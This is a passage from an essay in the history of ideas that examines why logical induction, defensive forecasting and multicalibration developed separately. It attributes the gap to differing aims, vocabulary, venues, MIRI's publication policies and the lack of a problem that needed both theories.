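Different aims explain more of the separation. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted to know how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power should treat unproved sentences. They trace this question through earlier work by philosophers, logicians and statisticians, including I. J. Good, who noticed in 1950 that coherent probabilities require knowing every logical consequence, and Leonard Savage and Ian Hacking, who both wrote about the problem in 1967. Nobody in that tradition was asking how to forecast the weather against an opponent, and researchers trying to stop lenders from ignoring good borrowers had no reason to search for work on the digits of π.

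One weakness of this account is that three of the logical induction authors, Garrabrant, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, weren't working only from philosophy. They had also written a 2016 paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, in the field where most later research on calibration takes place. But when *Logical Induction* compares its approach with methods that combine many predictors, it cites surveys of practical ensemble methods and not the theory of forecasting against an opponent.

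Second, the aims had moved closer together by 2020. Dwork and colleagues begin by asking what a probability can mean for an event that happens only once, such as one patient's survival. They cite a paper by Dawid in the philosophy journal *Synthese* on nine conceptions of probability, and they discuss forecasting research back to 1982. They had clearly looked well beyond fairness and cryptography, but they didn't cite Vovk or Shafer, whose project was to rebuild probability without assuming that true probabilities exist.

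It is easier to understand why "Outcome Indistinguishability" does not cite logical induction. Its definition compares real outcomes with simulated ones, while logical induction is distinctive for what it does when there is no outcome to compare, so the whole theory could be developed without it. Garrabrant and colleagues' failure to cite defensive forecasting seems more significant, because they had used a very similar fixed-point argument.

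### Different words for similar things

The vocabulary must have made the theories harder to find. People looking for earlier work usually start with titles and abstracts. The abstract of Garrabrant and colleagues contains "polynomial-time" and "pseudorandom", which a complexity theorist might search for, but neither "calibration" nor "forecast". The abstract of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues is about discrimination and subpopulations, with no mention of bets, markets or prices. A keyword search would probably have missed the link, though this doesn't prove that anyone searched and failed.

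Kosoy had to change the terminology even in a paper about the same method. Garrabrant and colleagues' "market" became a "forecaster", and their "traders" became "gamblers". Kosoy also told readers that they needed no prior knowledge of logical inductors or defensive forecasting. That made the paper easier to read, but it also let readers use the theorem without looking up either source.

Sometimes the same word meant different things. Dwork and colleagues complain that writers on pseudorandomness use "test" and "distinguisher" interchangeably. Both a good forecaster and the true probabilities should pass a test, but neither of a distinguisher's two answers counts as a pass.

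By this definition a trader is a test, because large profits count against the forecasts and a trader has no expected profit when the forecasts are the true probabilities. When outcomes arrive promptly, a distinguisher's advantage can be rewritten as the average profit of a bet, so logical induction does have something to offer a theory of distinguishers. But seeing this takes some algebra, and a reader who took the difference between tests and distinguishers seriously might have concluded that logical induction belonged with the older forecasting results and had little to offer such a theory.

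Both literatures used the term "sleeping experts". In online learning, an expert is any rule that gives predictions, and a sleeping expert gives them only in some rounds. For example, one expert might give predictions only for borrowers who rent, and another only for borrowers under 30. The forecaster has to do about as well as each expert in the rounds when that expert gives predictions, which is close to requiring good forecasts in overlapping groups.

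Kosoy notes that when only the next observation matters, examples like the one with repeated pairs reduce to the sleeping experts setting, and cites a 1997 paper by Yoav Freund and colleagues. Dwork and colleagues say that Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour proved a multicalibration-style guarantee for sleeping experts in 2007. Either group could have found the other through work on sleeping experts, but that work would have helped only someone who already suspected a connection.

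### Length and missing rates

The logical induction paper is about 130 pages long, with more than 40 pages of proofs in its appendices. The 2005 paper on defensive forecasting is eight pages long, so a busy researcher would be much more likely to finish it.

The length of the logical induction paper probably discouraged some readers, but it can't be the main reason the connection stayed weak. If it were, defensive forecasting should have reached computer science quickly, and it didn't. A shortened version of the logical induction paper has also been available since 2017, and Kosoy cites that version.

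Logical induction's guarantees hold only in the limit, which is a more serious obstacle. Rob's complaint about missing rates would occur to many computer scientists, and Garrabrant and colleagues invite it by describing the running time as "abysmal" and the convergence bounds as uncomputable. Dwork and colleagues state how large a predictor has to be for a given tolerance. A researcher who needs such a bound can't get it from the logical induction criterion.

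But the same authors devote several paragraphs to a limit theorem by Sandroni from 2003, which is about infinite records of forecasts and outcomes. Its proof shows that a suitable forecasting method exists but doesn't give an algorithm, so it is less explicit than logical induction, which comes with a program. They discussed Sandroni's theorem because it was about tests of probability forecasts, which was plainly their subject too. So the lack of rates makes logical induction less useful to computer scientists, but doesn't explain why these authors wouldn't mention it.

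### Venues and personal contacts

The papers appeared in different venues, so someone who read only one venue would have missed most of them. The shortened version of the logical induction paper appeared at the conference Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge, which brings together logicians, economists, philosophers and computer scientists. The multicalibration paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, and the outcome indistinguishability paper at the Symposium on Theory of Computing, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science. Foster and Vohra had published in *Biometrika*, a statistics journal, and Sandroni in a game theory journal.

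However, Garrabrant and colleagues also posted their paper in 2016 to the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, an online archive where complexity theorists share new results, often before a conference has accepted them. Dwork and colleagues cite a 2020 report by Oded Goldreich on counting cliques from the same archive, so logical induction was available in a place where they looked for papers.

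The groups also had personal connections. Garrabrant and colleagues thank Scott Aaronson, a well-known complexity theorist, for comments and discussions, and say that one of his essays helped inspire their approach, which limits bookmakers to polynomial time. They also thank Paul Christiano, who had trained in theoretical computer science and, eight years after their paper, co-wrote the paper on heuristic estimators that uses multiaccuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues thank Jacob Steinhardt, who wrote a widely read 2016 paper on AI safety problems with Christiano and others.

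The logical induction team was at most two introductions away from the multicalibration team. We can't tell from an acknowledgement what people talked about, and Steinhardt may never have mentioned logical induction or seen any reason to. But these contacts make it hard to argue that alignment researchers and computer scientists were simply cut off from each other, since they could get each other's papers and reach people who could have explained them.

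Publication venue doesn't explain the neglect of defensive forecasting either. Vovk published the improved algorithm K29* in the journal *Theoretical Computer Science* in 2007, but Dwork and colleagues, all theoretical computer scientists, didn't cite it thirteen years later.

### MIRI's secrecy and the turn to language models

In November 2018, a year after multicalibration was introduced, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default. It was concerned that some results might speed up the development of dangerous AI, and it wanted its researchers to think without first deciding whether each idea was safe to share. If someone at MIRI later noticed the similarity between multicalibration and logical induction, outsiders might never have heard about it.

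The policy came too late to explain why the 2016 paper left out defensive forecasting. It also didn't withdraw anything already public, so computer scientists could still read and cite logical induction. Some related work was still published. In 2023, Abram Demski of MIRI, with Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, published an extension of logical induction to decisions in the same conference series as the shortened paper. The policy probably reduced the follow-up papers, talks and students through which other fields usually learn about a theory, but there is no way to tell by how much.

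The opportunity to connect the theories had mostly passed by January 2024, when MIRI changed course again. It announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time without a halt to the development of more powerful AI. With that view, it had little reason to spend years on a better theory of forecasting.

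Meanwhile, most alignment researchers had turned to language models, which anyone can run and test, unlike the ideal reasoner that logical induction describes. For researchers studying whether a model was deceptive, or whether people could supervise it, finding earlier work related to a 2016 theorem was less urgent. This is a guess about motives, but it fits the fact that few people have tried to use logical induction in practice.

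The turn to language models mainly hurt logical induction, the hardest of these theories to run. It seems to have helped outcome indistinguishability, which had a use in debates between models, and multicalibration, which could correct a real model's confidence scores. It may also have brought those two theories closer to alignment research than they would otherwise have been.

### A comparison without the alignment boundary

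If the boundary between alignment and the rest of computer science had been the main obstacle, someone should have quickly connected defensive forecasting and multicalibration, which both fall outside alignment. Both theories came from university researchers and concern probability forecasts for ordinary outcomes.

The earliest paper that clearly connects defensive forecasting with multicalibration seems to be one that Dwork and colleagues finished in November 2024, seven years after the first multicalibration paper and nearly twenty years after the first paper on defensive forecasting. In 2025, Perdomo and Recht still described defensive forecasting as a set of "underappreciated" techniques. If specialists in prediction had overlooked it for two decades, it isn't surprising that a group of alignment researchers overlooked it too in 2016.

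Logical induction and multicalibration have gone nine years without a direct connection. If seven years is a normal delay without the boundary, the boundary may have added only a few years, though one comparison is very little evidence. Other delays in this subject were longer than seven years. The first betting version of Levin's theorem was published 29 years after the theorem, and multicalibration came eight years after the regularity lemma it extends. Rediscovery has been common here even among people who could easily have understood each other's papers.

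The problem of forecasting new links in a professional network finally brought defensive forecasting and multicalibration together. Dwork and colleagues were working on this problem, which involves far too many possible patterns to check one at a time. Existing online algorithms either went through every distinguisher or relied on a separate learning algorithm that might be slow, whereas the kernels in Vovk's K29* could cover infinitely many distinguishers at once.

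Kernel methods had been standard in machine learning for more than twenty years, but as far as Dwork and colleagues knew, nobody had used them before in research on fairness for many groups. With kernels, the error bound can get worse by a factor of m if the tests include m arbitrary groups with no structure in common. The method is most attractive when the tests are related to each other, as patterns in a network are. The original fairness problem used a list of groups, so it gave researchers less reason to use kernels.

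The connection also depended heavily on Juan Perdomo. In 2022, Perdomo and Michael Kim, one of the inventors of multicalibration, wrote a paper on forecasts that affect outcomes. Perdomo then co-wrote the 2024 paper with Dwork and others, the 2025 survey of defensive forecasting with Recht, and the 2026 reduction from online learning to multicalibration with Farina. Perdomo's own 2025 paper on social forecasts also uses both theories.

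Kosoy did similar work in alignment research, connecting logical induction to defensive forecasting and developing the optimal estimators that resemble multiaccuracy. But the estimators were published before multicalibration had a name, and the theorem on incomplete models was a tool for studying partly predictable environments, so Kosoy had no need to compare either with research on fairness. Nobody with Perdomo's knowledge of multicalibration seems to have had a problem that needed logical induction.

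The best explanation for the missing link is probably that, for most of the period, no obvious problem needed both theories, so no one had a strong reason to learn both. The two theories overlap most when outcomes arrive promptly, and computer scientists already had better algorithms, with explicit rates, for that case. Logical induction has most to add when outcomes arrive late or never, but lenders eventually learn who repaid, and hospitals learn who survived. The other causes made the link harder to notice, but a researcher with a problem that needed both theories could have overcome them.

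This explanation is an inference and could be wrong, but it fits what happened when alignment researchers found problems that resembled those of multicalibration. Christiano and colleagues borrowed multiaccuracy for heuristic estimators, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues used outcome indistinguishability for debate. Neither group needed a survey of all the theories together to do this.
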